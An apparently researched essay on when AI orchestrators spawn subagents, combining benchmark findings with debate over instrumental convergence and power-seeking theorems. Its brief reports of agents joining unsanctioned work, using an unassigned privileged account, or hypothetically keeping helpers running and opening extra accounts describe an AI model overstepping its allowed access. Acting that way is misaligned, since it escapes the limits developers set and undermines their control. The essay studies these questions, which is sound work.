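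It also avoided adding to the most expensive context in the project. Lu and colleagues recorded 219 calls to the orchestrator, at an average cost of $40, and 967 to the proof writer, at an average of $8. They attribute the orchestrator's higher cost to the large context each call carried. These records cover the whole project, which cost $20,206, and don't show what the same proofs would have cost if the orchestrator had written them.

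This case shows that a capable model will readily use subagents when it is told to and the work requires them, but it doesn't show why the model responds so well to those instructions. The commercial developers may have rewarded delegation during training, or the models may have learned from human writing that large projects need several people.

### Habits of deployed models

Anthropic writes in its documentation that Claude Opus 4.8 "tends to spawn fewer subagents by default", presumably fewer than earlier versions, and that users can change this with a prompt. The company's sample prompt tells the model not to spawn a subagent for something it can finish in a single response, such as reorganizing a function it can already see, and to spawn several at once when a task involves many items or files.

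Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* lists delegation to subagents among the behaviours that most often need adjusting. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to its programming tool, advises users to direct Claude toward subagents when a task requires exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts. The museum table has twelve independent parts, so it would qualify. This advice suggests that Claude doesn't always delegate such tasks by itself.

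These observations describe habits, and the training behind them is not public. Claude Opus 4.8 might spawn fewer subagents because spawning declined during training that rewarded only results. Anthropic might equally have trained it to avoid unnecessary subagents, which cost money and can interfere with each other's work. Either kind of training would lead to the same sentence in a prompting guide. A short instruction can change how often the model spawns subagents, which suggests that it can still delegate. A model that had lost the skill would delegate badly when asked.

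METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a security test had joined unsanctioned work begun by other agents. The agents were already running, so the report is evidence about cooperation among existing agents, not about a tendency to create new ones.

### Conditions behind the spawning

In none of the three systems did a model have to discover spawning from a reward for results.

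| System | Source of the first spawning | Obstacle to working alone | Charge for helpers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 500,000 worked examples | A context of 4,096 tokens | None |
| *E³-Orch*, without the cost reward | A design in which every subtask goes to a subagent | The orchestrator cannot carry out subtasks | None |
| Lu and colleagues | A prompt that asks for delegation | A project too large for any context | Unknown, since the models are commercial |

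The model that Zheng and colleagues trained on contest mathematics had a cold start and free computation but still largely stopped branching, so those two conditions are not enough by themselves. One important difference from Countdown is that the model's parallel paths used up space in the main context. In Countdown, each child thread has its own 4,096 tokens, which adds capacity that the parent can't get any other way.

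The tasks differ too. A Countdown search divides easily into separate parts, and a child searching another part can find a solution the parent would have missed. But two paths through a contest problem often repeat the same argument.

Two further training runs would help separate these explanations. In the first, the parallel model would have a context long enough for a complete serial search. If the number of child threads no longer rose, the context limit caused most of the growth. In the second, the context would stay at 4,096 tokens, but the reward would include a small penalty for every token. The number of threads should then level off when the penalty for one more thread equals the reward gained from its added accuracy, and with a high enough penalty the model should go back to searching alone. Pan and colleagues report neither run, so their result shows that spawning can grow under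 a reward for correct answers, but only for a model that already spawned often, had little room to work alone and was not penalized for using helpers.

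## When helpers are worth their cost

Pan and colleagues' puzzle model learned to spawn more helpers and Zheng and colleagues' mathematics model learned to branch less, and both ended up using help roughly where it was worthwhile. So an orchestrator that falls back to working alone may be stuck, unable to reach a better strategy, or it may be making the right choice. Only the first case needs a special explanation, because an agent that seeks useful means to its goals has no reason to seek helpers that aren't useful.

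The value of a helper is what it adds minus what it costs to use:

value = gain in success or speed − (briefing + waiting + merging + repairing)

Briefing means writing instructions that a subagent can follow without the orchestrator's context. Waiting is the time lost until the slowest subagent finishes. Merging combines the results, and repairing fixes any that are wrong or don't fit together, such as floor areas in mixed units. The terms need a common unit, so someone has to decide how much a minute or a percentage point of accuracy is worth.

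### Hand-offs in a sequential task

In a strictly sequential task, every step needs the result of the step before it, so two agents can't usefully work at the same time. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a preprint that compares teams of agents with networks of genes, sets out what it costs to divide such a task. With k steps and h hand-offs, and the same cost for each hand-off, the formula is

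cost = k · c_step + h · (c_comm + c_recon)

Here c_step is the effort of taking a step, c_comm is the effort of writing and reading a message, and c_recon is the effort of working out what the message left out. Only the first term applies to a single agent, because its earlier results are still in its context.

Banu's example is a bug fix with three steps: interpreting a failed test, finding the cause and writing the patch. If each step takes 100 tokens, a single agent needs 300. Three agents need two hand-offs, each with 25 tokens of communication and 20 of reconstruction, so they use 390 tokens. They also take longer, because each step must wait for the previous one. The extra 90 tokens are justified only if one of the agents has information or abilities that the others lack. Banu calls these illustrative figures design calculations, not measurements.

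The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that a message written from an agent's context can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. A summary usually contains less, so a helper working from one may have to reconstruct what is missing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the same inequality to argue that a single agent that uses its context perfectly does at least as well as a team that works from messages.

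However, real models don't use long contexts perfectly. When the context becomes polluted, as it can on the museum table, a short message may be more useful than the context it came from, and the inequality no longer gives the single agent an advantage.

To test the argument, Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team equal budgets of thinking tokens, the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, and asked them questions that required connecting several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent across four models and two benchmarks, and a team that worked in sequence averaged 37.6. With 100 tokens, the team averaged 36.4 percent and the single agent 29.0, but that budget is too small for either to do much useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from it.

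The loss can be much larger when agents have to act. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. On PlanCraft, where agents make objects in the video game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8 percent of the time and the teams between 17.0 and 34.6 percent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although both were immediately available. A third agent did the only necessary work. An orchestrator would be right to learn to stop spawning subagents on such tasks.

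### Subtasks that can run side by side

When subtasks are independent, Banu's formula for the time saved is

speed-up = total time of all subtasks / (time of the longest subtask + assigning + combining)

Suppose an orchestrator has to assess a supplier, which requires a legal review, a security check and a cost estimate. Each takes 8 minutes, and assigning the work and combining the results take 2 minutes in total. A single agent needs 24 minutes. With three subagents working in parallel, the orchestrator finishes in 8 + 2 = 10 minutes, which is 2.4 times as fast.

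Even in this favourable case, using subagents shortens the elapsed time but raises the total work from 24 to 26 minutes. As with critical steps, an uneven division removes most of the advantage. If the legal review took 20 minutes and the other two jobs 2 minutes each, the speed-up would be only 24/22, or about 1.1.

Helpers can also improve the result when subtasks are independent. On a benchmark of work for junior financial analysts, Kim and colleagues found that teams with a coordinator succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent for single agents. In a typical division of the work, one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The researchers matched the maximum number of iterations, but they reported that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, so extra computation may explain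 some of the gain.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that additional agents start to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. If so, reinforcement learning can make subagents less worthwhile by making the orchestrator better at working alone. But the threshold is rough. The statistical model behind it explains only about 37 percent of the variation in results it was not fitted to, and OpenAI's models scored 46.5 percent on the financial tasks when working alone but 79 percent in coordinated teams.

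### Coding agents with and without subagents

Software projects fall between these two extremes. Agents can write different parts at the same time, but the parts have to work together. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent has to write a Python library that matches a written description. In ProgramBench, it has to copy an existing program, which it can run to compare results. Hidden tests determine the score.

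In one set-up the agent worked alone, and in the other a sentence in the prompt allowed it to delegate when useful. It delegated in every run where it was allowed to, typically to between seven and ten subagents. These are the results with the model GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles:

| | NL2Repo, alone | NL2Repo, with subagents | ProgramBench, alone | ProgramBench, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
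| Tests passed at the end | 67.7% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| Average time | 26.6 min | 19.3 min | 39.3 min | 40.2 min |
| Average cost | $3.02 | $11.56 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| Tests passed after 5 minutes | 16.9% | 47.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Tests passed after spending $3 | 67.1% | 31.5% | 67.6% | 0% |

The gains in the final score are small compared with the noise. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. Two newer models also gained from subagents on ProgramBench, by 1.5 and 4.7 points, but one task accounted for more than half of the larger gain.

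When the main agent delegated to a weaker, cheaper model, it scored more than 2 points lower on both benchmarks than when it worked alone. The small subagents that the Kimi Team used early in training may have had the same effect.

On sixteen hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points, from 56.4. Lyu and colleagues noticed that the single agent tended to stop as soon as its own narrow checks passed, so they told it to explore the original program first, record its behaviour and check everything it had recorded before finishing. This instruction raised the average by 6.7 points and the cost by 50 percent, while subagents raised the cost by 275 percent. Much of the subagents' contribution was extra checking, which an agent can do alone. A few tasks account for most of the gain from the instruction, though, since the median gain was only 1.3 points with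 the instruction and 4.9 with subagents.

With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the gain from subagents on these tasks fell to 2.8 points. The single agent already worked much longer before stopping, and the instruction to check more no longer helped.

Subagents had a clearer advantage in one very long run. Lyu and colleagues kept agents working for hours on three hard tasks by telling them to continue whenever they stopped. When the task was a program that displays differences between files, the agent with subagents finished 16.2 points ahead and also led at equal cost. It divided its code into 22 files, while the single agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one. On a tool for compressing style sheets, the two scored about the same. On a compiler, the agent with subagents finished 20.4 points behind, partly because its main agent added a check that rejected valid programs.

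Lyu and colleagues also restarted the single agent with an empty context every three hours. At first, the restarted agent made faster progress than one that continued its old session, but their final scores were usually close. An empty context is one thing a subagent provides, and restarting gave it to the single agent without a subagent.

In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 could delegate on ten ProgramBench tasks, and the amount it delegated roughly matched how much delegation helped. On six tasks, it started at most two subagents and scored within 2 points of what it scored alone. On the other four, it started between four and thirteen. Its score rose by between 12.6 and 18.6 points on three of those, and was above 99 percent with or without subagents on the fourth. The evidence is only suggestive because each set-up was run once, but it is what one would expect from a model that uses helpers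 where they improve its results.

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code on 354 tasks from five benchmarks, once with subagents enabled and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs. Enabling subagents multiplied token use by 1.41 to 3.31, depending on the product.

The effect of subagents on success depended on the size of the job. On SWE-Bench Verified, where most fixes are short, enabling subagents lowered Claude Code's success rate from 83 to 59 percent and Kimi Code's from 77 to 59, while Codex stayed at 71. On LoopsBench, which has the largest projects, Claude Code rose from 7.1 to 21.4 percent and Codex from 21.4 to 25.0, while Kimi Code stayed at 25.0. The LoopsBench sample had only 28 tasks, so Claude Code solved just four more with subagents than without.

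Li and colleagues read the records of all 1,062 runs with subagents enabled and found 804 coordination failures in 650 of them. Excessive delegation accounted for 19.2 percent of the failures. In these cases, the main agent launched so many subagents, or gave them so much to do, that it had too little time or computation left for essential work. Another 26.5 percent involved agents changing the same or related files without coordinating.

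In 5.8 percent of the failures, subagents ran in parallel but the essential work was still done sequentially. Kimi Code, for example, had to rebuild a program that highlights text in log files. It launched 17 subagents to investigate the program's behaviour but assigned none of them to write the replacement. The main agent waited for their reports and ran out of time while planning the code, so the result passed none of 785 tests. A reward that counted simultaneous subagents would have scored this run highly.

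Waiting for helpers can do just as much harm. In another task, which had a 40-minute limit, Kimi Code divided the 22 commands of a DNA-sequence processing program among 20 subagents and gave them two hours. Eighteen were still working at the 40-minute deadline, and the unfinished program passed 92 of 440 tests. The same division of labour might have worked well with a later deadline, so some of these failures reflect bad timing more than a bad decision to delegate.

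Delegation worked better when the main agent kept the central part of the job. Kimi Code rebuilt a library that extracts text from web pages by writing the core algorithm itself while eight subagents prepared other files and ran checks. It passed every test both with subagents and alone, but took 468 seconds with them and 734 seconds without.

### Tokens, money and elapsed time

Subagents usually use tokens less efficiently than a single agent. They have to read instructions, often repeat one another's searches, and produce results that another agent has to read. In Lyu and colleagues' tests on random tasks, the single agent matched or beat the version with subagents at equal cost.

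Subagents can reduce elapsed time, but parallel work doesn't guarantee it. They cut the average time on NL2Repo by about 27 percent. They saved no time on ProgramBench, where the tests run the whole program and nothing passes until the main agent has connected the parts. Li and colleagues found longer average times with subagents in 14 of 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Among 366 cases in which an agent solved the task both with and without subagents, using them was at least 20 percent faster in only 46.

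On NL2Repo, subagents saved 7.3 minutes per task and added $8.54 to the cost, or about $70 for each hour saved, ignoring the small gain in score. That may be reasonable for a company with an engineer waiting for the result, but poor value for someone who can leave the agent running overnight.

In training, the reward determines how much time and tokens matter. An outcome reward doesn't depend on either, a penalty on tokens favours working alone, and a limit on critical steps favours using subagents. The same orchestrator can therefore spawn too few subagents by one measure and the right number by another, so a claim that it under-spawns is incomplete without the measure.

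### How to tell a trap from a correct choice

The coding studies compare finished products, so they can't show why a policy stopped spawning during training. A developer could find out by training two copies of the same model. The control copy would receive only the outcome reward throughout. The other would also receive a bonus large enough to make it spawn regularly, and the developer would remove that bonus once the copy's delegated results stopped improving with practice. Both copies would get the same tasks, subagents and total training.

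In the earlier example, working alone succeeds 50 percent of the time and clumsy delegation succeeds 30 percent of the time. If practice raises delegation to 70 percent, the second copy should keep spawning subagents after the bonus ends and approach 70 percent success, while the control stays near 50 percent, stuck with the worse strategy. If practice raises delegation only to 45 percent, working alone is still the better choice, so spawning should decline in the second copy too, and both should end near 50 percent.

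The developer needs both the spawn rate and the success rate, because neither is enough alone:

| Spawning after the bonus ends | Success compared with the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Higher | The control was in a trap |
| Falls to the control's level | The same | Working alone was correct for these tasks and this reward |
| Stays high | The same | The reward is indifferent, though subagents may save time |
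| Stays high | Lower | Training has not yet removed a harmful habit |
| Falls to the control's level | Higher | Practice taught something useful that doesn't require subagents |

The stage after the bonus has to be long. In the one-choice model, a habit that lowers success by 2 percentage points takes ten times as long to disappear as one that lowers it by 20, because spawning declines at a rate proportional to its disadvantage. The developer would also have to test each copy on about 200 independent tasks to detect a difference between 50 and 60 percent success at two standard errors, and repeat the training to rule out a lucky run.

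It would also help to require both copies to do the same tasks once with subagents and once without. This would measure the value of delegation directly, even for a copy that almost never chooses it. The tasks should include some that divide easily, like the museum table, and some that don't, like crafting a wall in Minecraft, because an average spawn rate of 50 percent could come from a model that delegates only the first kind or from one that delegates at random.

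The answer would still apply only to the subagents tested, because an orchestrator might be right to ignore weak subagents but not strong ones.

None of the orchestrators described so far has completed both halves of this test. The Kimi Team removed its bonus but published no control. Zheng and colleagues' parallel-thinking model branched less once its bonus ended, but its accuracy kept rising, so branching less looks more like a correct choice than a trap. Su and colleagues' visual-tool model suggests a trap instead, since it used its tools more even as the bonus shrank and outscored the version that never had one.

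## What a default drive toward acquiring helpers would predict

An orchestrator that works alone is evidence against a default drive toward acquiring helpers only if the drive would have made it behave differently. The idea that AI systems will have such drives goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One is a drive to acquire resources, which he paired with a drive to use them efficiently.

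Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument in its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include acquiring resources, self-preservation and better technology. He also describes a kind of helper, a space probe that builds copies of itself, though he doesn't discuss subagents. With a single launch, an agent could gather material from a large part of the universe.

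The word "drive" can cover three claims. An agent might want helpers for their own sake, or it might seek them when it judges that they would serve a goal. The third claim is that, for most goals an agent could have, the best policy keeps many options open.

### Helpers as an end and as a means

An agent that wanted helpers for their own sake would spawn subagents even for a task it could finish in one step, and would accept a somewhat worse result to have them. Bostrom does not predict this. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and sometimes resists. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file them. A developer might create a desire for helpers by rewarding spawning until the model valued it for its own sake, but that desire would not be a default drive.

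Bostrom claims that agents seek resources as a means to other goals, so whether they seek them depends on how hard they are to get. He notes that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may often find it not worth the effort. He also says that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. By the same reasoning, an orchestrator that does the work well by itself has little need for subagents.

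If using more resources has no downside, even a modest goal can justify acquiring more and more of them. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep recounting them, because each count slightly raises the chance that it has succeeded. An orchestrator could treat the museum table in the same way. Suppose the finished table has four errors and each new group of subagents finds and fixes half of those that remain. On average, the first four groups remove 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 errors. If launching subagents has no downside, the orchestrator always has a reason to launch another group. If launching a group is as bad as leaving 0.4 errors in the table, it should stop after the third.

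To seek helpers as a means, an agent must also see that they would be useful, which Bostrom thinks becomes more likely as intelligence increases. A capable planner could work out that subagents would speed up work on the museum table without ever having used one. An agent that learns to use subagents only through trial and error can't anticipate that benefit.

Bostrom adds that we can predict the kinds of means an agent will pursue better than the specific actions it will take. An orchestrator that ignores its subagents but uses every step and token it can get may still be seeking resources, just not helpers.

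### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the statistical claim into a theorem. They don't assume that the agent wants power or thinks about it. Instead, they ask which actions are optimal for most of the goals it could have. Their main results assume the following:

- The environment is a finite Markov decision process. It has a finite number of states and actions, the agent can observe the current state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action.
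- The reward depends only on the states the agent visits.
- The policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn more reward.
- The environment has a particular symmetry. The options that follow one action must contain a copy of the options that follow the other, so that swapping pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one.

In the theorem, "most reward functions" means that, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways to reassign its rewards among the states favour the action with more options as favour the alternative.

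For example, suppose an agent can go left to one end state or right to a junction that leads to two others, and it stays forever in the end state it reaches. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three end states in six ways. In four of them, the highest reward is on the right, so going right is optimal. Shutdown is like the single end state on the left, so Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid it.

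This example uses a result about average reward over unlimited time. The result compares the long-run patterns of states available after each choice, and it requires that these patterns share no states with any other long-run pattern that could be best. A second result holds for any discount rate, which determines how much later rewards count, but it requires the options to match at every step, not just in the long run. The agent must also have no other route to the states that follow either action. Turner and colleagues call the necessary symmetries hard to satisfy.

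They define power at a state s as the average, over a range of reward functions, of the best result the agent could get from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, V* is the value of the best policy starting from s, and R(s) is the reward at s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state, permanently in both cases, has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

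Actions that lead to more power aren't always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with power 2/3. Going north is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the others it is a detour.

The tendency can be much stronger than a bare majority. Turner and Tadepalli show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that it grows with the number of symmetries. In one toy environment, they raise the guaranteed share of reassignments that favour avoiding a dead end from one half to three quarters. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death optimal for the player in the video game Pac-Man.

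The theorem is relevant to spawning only if subagents make more outcomes possible, as they do when a step limit keeps an agent from finishing the museum table alone. But an orchestrator that launches its whole allowance of subagents at once can't use them later, so keeping options open may mean holding some in reserve.

### Optimal policies and policies that are stuck

The theorem is about the policy that would earn the most reward, and an orchestrator in serial collapse may not have that policy. As in the one-choice model, training may have made it stop spawning before it learned to delegate well, even though skilled delegation would earn more. An orchestrator can therefore stop spawning without contradicting the theorem.

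Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove superintelligent agents will seek power. They still expect their main conclusions to generalize.

They also give an example of an agent that hasn't discovered its best actions. The agent first chooses between two rooms. In the left room, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. The right room has three end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number, and every other action leads to the third. An optimal agent has more power in the right room. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly find only one end state there and both on the left, so in practice the left room gives it more power. Turner and colleagues therefore define another version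 of power, based on the best policy the agent knows.

Skilled delegation may be like those two rare actions. An orchestrator that has never written good instructions can do less with subagents than an optimal orchestrator could, and perhaps less than it can do alone. If so, working alone gives it more power, as measured by what it knows how to do. This is only an analogy, because the example comes with a definition but no theorem about how such agents behave.

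Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Any such extension has to assume that the learning process responds to rewards for the action in question, and it can't respond to rewards for spawning if no attempt includes a spawn call.

### Philosophical objections and replies

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) argues that Bostrom is too quick to infer that what is useful is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Skilled subagents would be useful to an orchestrator that still delegates badly, but practicing delegation may hurt its results on the current task more than it helps them.

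Some people have replied to Gallow that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence much less. He answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. His answer is less persuasive for orchestrators, because their developers decide whether to count tokens and time as costs in training.

Gallow then asks which choices to expect from an agent with random desires. If it makes a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would bring it more resources. With three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In a series of choices, it also tends to keep its current desires and to favour actions that allow more choices later, but Gallow finds no bias toward acquiring resources.

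Having more choices is different from having more resources. Suppose an agent must take one of ten prizes, and a different one is on offer each day. Nine of its ten possible plans begin with waiting, so if its desires are random, it will probably wait on the first day. Now suppose the agent can either play Russian roulette or take a safe option that ends the game, and it faces the same choice each time it survives. According to Gallow, it will be biased toward playing, because playing can lead to more choices.

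One reply is that resources are valuable because they help an agent pursue its goals later, and a one-off choice leaves this out. Gallow's sequential examples include later choices, but none of them lets the agent build up something it could use for many purposes. He may have found no bias toward resources partly because of the decisions he modelled. He says he sees no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent could face.

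Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also separates what would help an agent from what it will pursue. He mainly disputes the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, but one of his objections applies to helpers too. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. When Turner and colleagues permute the rewards, they include many goals that no developer would choose, but we want to know what agents will do under the rewards developers use.

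Turner and colleagues had already conceded that designers try to specify good reward functions, but replied that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This reply is weaker for subagents, because a developer can easily count the tokens they use and penalize that use in the reward. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* used far fewer tokens on subagents when its reward included such a penalty.

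Thorstad also distinguishes between what training rewards and what a model learns to pursue. An orchestrator trained with a bonus for spawning subagents may spawn them often out of simple habit, or it may have learned to judge when help is useful. We can't tell which from the reward alone.

It can also be unclear whether a means serves a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the dangerous conclusions. On one common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but whether it does depends on the alternative it is compared with. Clumsy delegation makes a correct museum table more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than working alone would.

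Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise the possibility that AI systems could want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction, just as a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals. Similarly, a preference for helpers could be real but too weak to justify launching many subagents.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects a different part of Bostrom's thesis, the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that giving up a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent still has. One reply in an online discussion of the paper is that AI systems may well judge the future by their present values, as people roughly do, and so have a reason to protect those values. The dispute has little bearing on resource acquisition, because an agent can seek resources for a goal as long as it has that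 goal. It matters more for helpers that an agent would keep for later tasks, since their value depends on what the agent will want then.

### Spending an allowance and gaining a resource

These arguments are about acquiring resources, and it isn't obvious that spawning a subagent is acquisition at all. A model that Benson-Tilsen and Soares published in 2015, which Thorstad summarizes, offers a way to tell. An agent divides its resources among several regions of the world, and at each step

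resources next = resources left unspent + resources that the spent ones produce

A "cheap lunch" is a strategy that returns at least the resources it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent with no preferences about a region will take resources from it whenever a cheap lunch there would help the agent get more of what it wants elsewhere. An agent that does care about the region will still do so if it would gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

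An orchestrator that spawns subagents in the ordinary way does not end the task with more of them. If it has an allowance of 300 and launches six, it has 294 left. The six do their jobs, return their messages and disappear. The user has a museum table, but the orchestrator's allowance for the next task is no larger.

Within a task, spawning looks more like acquisition, but the orchestrator gains nothing that lasts beyond it. In the Kimi Team's WideSearch tests, the orchestrator could use one of its own 100 steps to launch a subagent that had another 100. The Kimi Team had granted all those steps in advance, a subagent could use them only for the job it received, and none were left when the task ended.

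Other helpers would be clearer cases of acquisition. An orchestrator might deliver the table but leave a subagent running on a rented server for later use. It might open a second account to get a 301st subagent. Or it might set up an assistant to maintain a database of museums, which would make every later table easier. Bostrom's self-reproducing probes go further, because they persist, multiply and bring back new material. Exceeding the allowance without permission would be especially strong evidence, since a subagent may persist only because the developer wanted a permanent assistant or the software failed to close it.

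Training on separate tasks gives an orchestrator little reason to acquire lasting helpers. If the reward for one museum table depends only on that table, a helper's usefulness for the next table doesn't increase the reward. An orchestrator trained this way could learn to use its allowance of helpers perfectly without learning to seek more.

Spawning subagents within an allowance still bears on whether agents seek helpers as a means to an end, because the agent has to judge whether help is worth the overhead. But it only weakly tests the broader claim about resources.

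### Predictions in four situations

The table covers cases where the orchestrator has an allowance of subagents but can also work alone. Helpers are "useful" if skilled delegation would improve the results enough to justify the resources it uses, and "unfamiliar" if the orchestrator has had little practice with them. The last row shows what happens after a developer stops rewarding spawning and rewards only results.

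| Situation | The agent wants helpers for their own sake | The agent seeks helpers when it judges them useful | Optimal policies tend to keep options open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers are useful and familiar | It spawns more subagents than the task needs | It spawns until another subagent would cost more than it adds | The optimal policy uses helpers if that earns the most reward, but may hold some in reserve |
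| Helpers are useful but unfamiliar | It keeps trying them, even while its results are worse | It tries them if it can foresee the benefit and the practice is worth the cost; otherwise it works alone | No prediction, because a policy that is still learning is not optimal |
| Helpers are useless | It spawns anyway, unless the loss is too large | It works alone, unless it misjudges their value | The optimal policy works alone if helpers reduce the reward, and may do either if they are free |
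| A spawning bonus has ended | It keeps spawning even where helpers don't improve results, unless further training removes the desire | It keeps spawning only where it judges that helpers are worth their cost | The optimal policy depends only on the new reward; there is no prediction about how the trained policy will change |

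## Whether under-spawning is evidence against the drive

Serial collapse looks like a counterexample to the claim that capable agents acquire helpers by default, but no one appears to have made this argument in print. Nor does anyone appear to have argued the converse, that an orchestrator which spawns freely shows a drive to acquire helpers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, comes close to the subject in *Kimi K2.5*, his review of the Moonshot AI model of the same name. He is uneasy that the company made agent swarms a central feature without discussing catastrophic risks, and he quotes a user who says a tight budget forced the orchestrator to learn to divide its work. He doesn't infer anything from this about what the model tends to seek.

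The argument therefore has to be assembled from its parts:

1. An agent with a default drive toward acquiring helpers would spawn subagents unprompted when they were available, useful and known to be useful.
2. Trained orchestrators did not spawn subagents unless they also received a reward for it.
3. Those orchestrators had subagents that were available, useful and known to be useful.
4. So those orchestrators did not have the drive.

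The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is open to doubt.

### Useful helpers and necessary ones

The claim that an agent with the drive would spawn subagents whenever they are useful relies on a step that Gallow disputes, from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the claim about what would help Goal Realization and the claim about what the agent will do Goal Pursuit. He argues that Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because agents have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An orchestrator may likewise have learned to save tokens or keep its work simple, and those habits could outweigh the benefit of help.

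Spawning is more like collecting a salary than robbing a bank, though, because an orchestrator that launches subagents within its allowance harms nobody and uses only what the developer gave it. Thorstad grants that most people sometimes pursue money, and says he hopes to be paid every month. So if an orchestrator has some use for helpers, moral scruples don't explain why it doesn't launch them.

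An experiment on shortcuts creates more difficulty for the premise. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave ten models seven tasks that a remote office assistant might do. In one, the model has to submit a training job before a deadline. It can ask for more computing quota through the official procedure or submit the job under a more privileged account that it wasn't assigned. The researchers ran each task in eight versions, which differed in whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether the shortcut helped and whether the official route worked.

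The official route was open, and the models mostly used it. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. Among the versions that permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points more often when it helped with the job than when it didn't (16 more attempts out of 210). Judging from the published differences, though, they took the shortcut in fewer than one attempt in ten even when it was both permitted and useful.

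Blocking the official route had a much larger effect, raising the rate by 15.7 points even though the rules forbade the shortcut. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

Most of these shortcuts don't involve helpers, so the results carry over only by analogy. If orchestrators resemble these models, however, one that can finish the museum table alone may ignore its subagents, even though it would use them readily if it couldn't. An agent can therefore respond to instrumental incentives and still not use a useful means when a familiar one is enough. The premise is more plausible if "useful" means so clearly better than working alone that switching is worthwhile. This change makes the third premise harder to satisfy, because an orchestrator's subagents now have to meet the higher standard.

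### A short and uneven record

Few researchers have measured how often orchestrators spawn subagents without a reward for it. Zheng and colleagues report the clearest figures, but for reasoning paths rather than subagents. The ParaManager paper plots only the number of turns, and *Kimi K2.5* describes serial collapse without giving a rate.

Publication bias may also skew the record. A team whose orchestrator spawned subagents readily from the start would have no problem or fix to report, so it would have less reason to write about spawning. A team whose orchestrator never recovered from collapse might not publish either. We can't count the unpublished cases of either kind, so the few published ones are a poor guide to how common collapse is.

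Still, some orchestrators probably did stop spawning subagents, though we don't know how many or how completely. The Kimi Team describe serial collapse as a failure even though they do not presume parallel work to be better, and Su and colleagues measured a similar decline in a model's use of visual tools.

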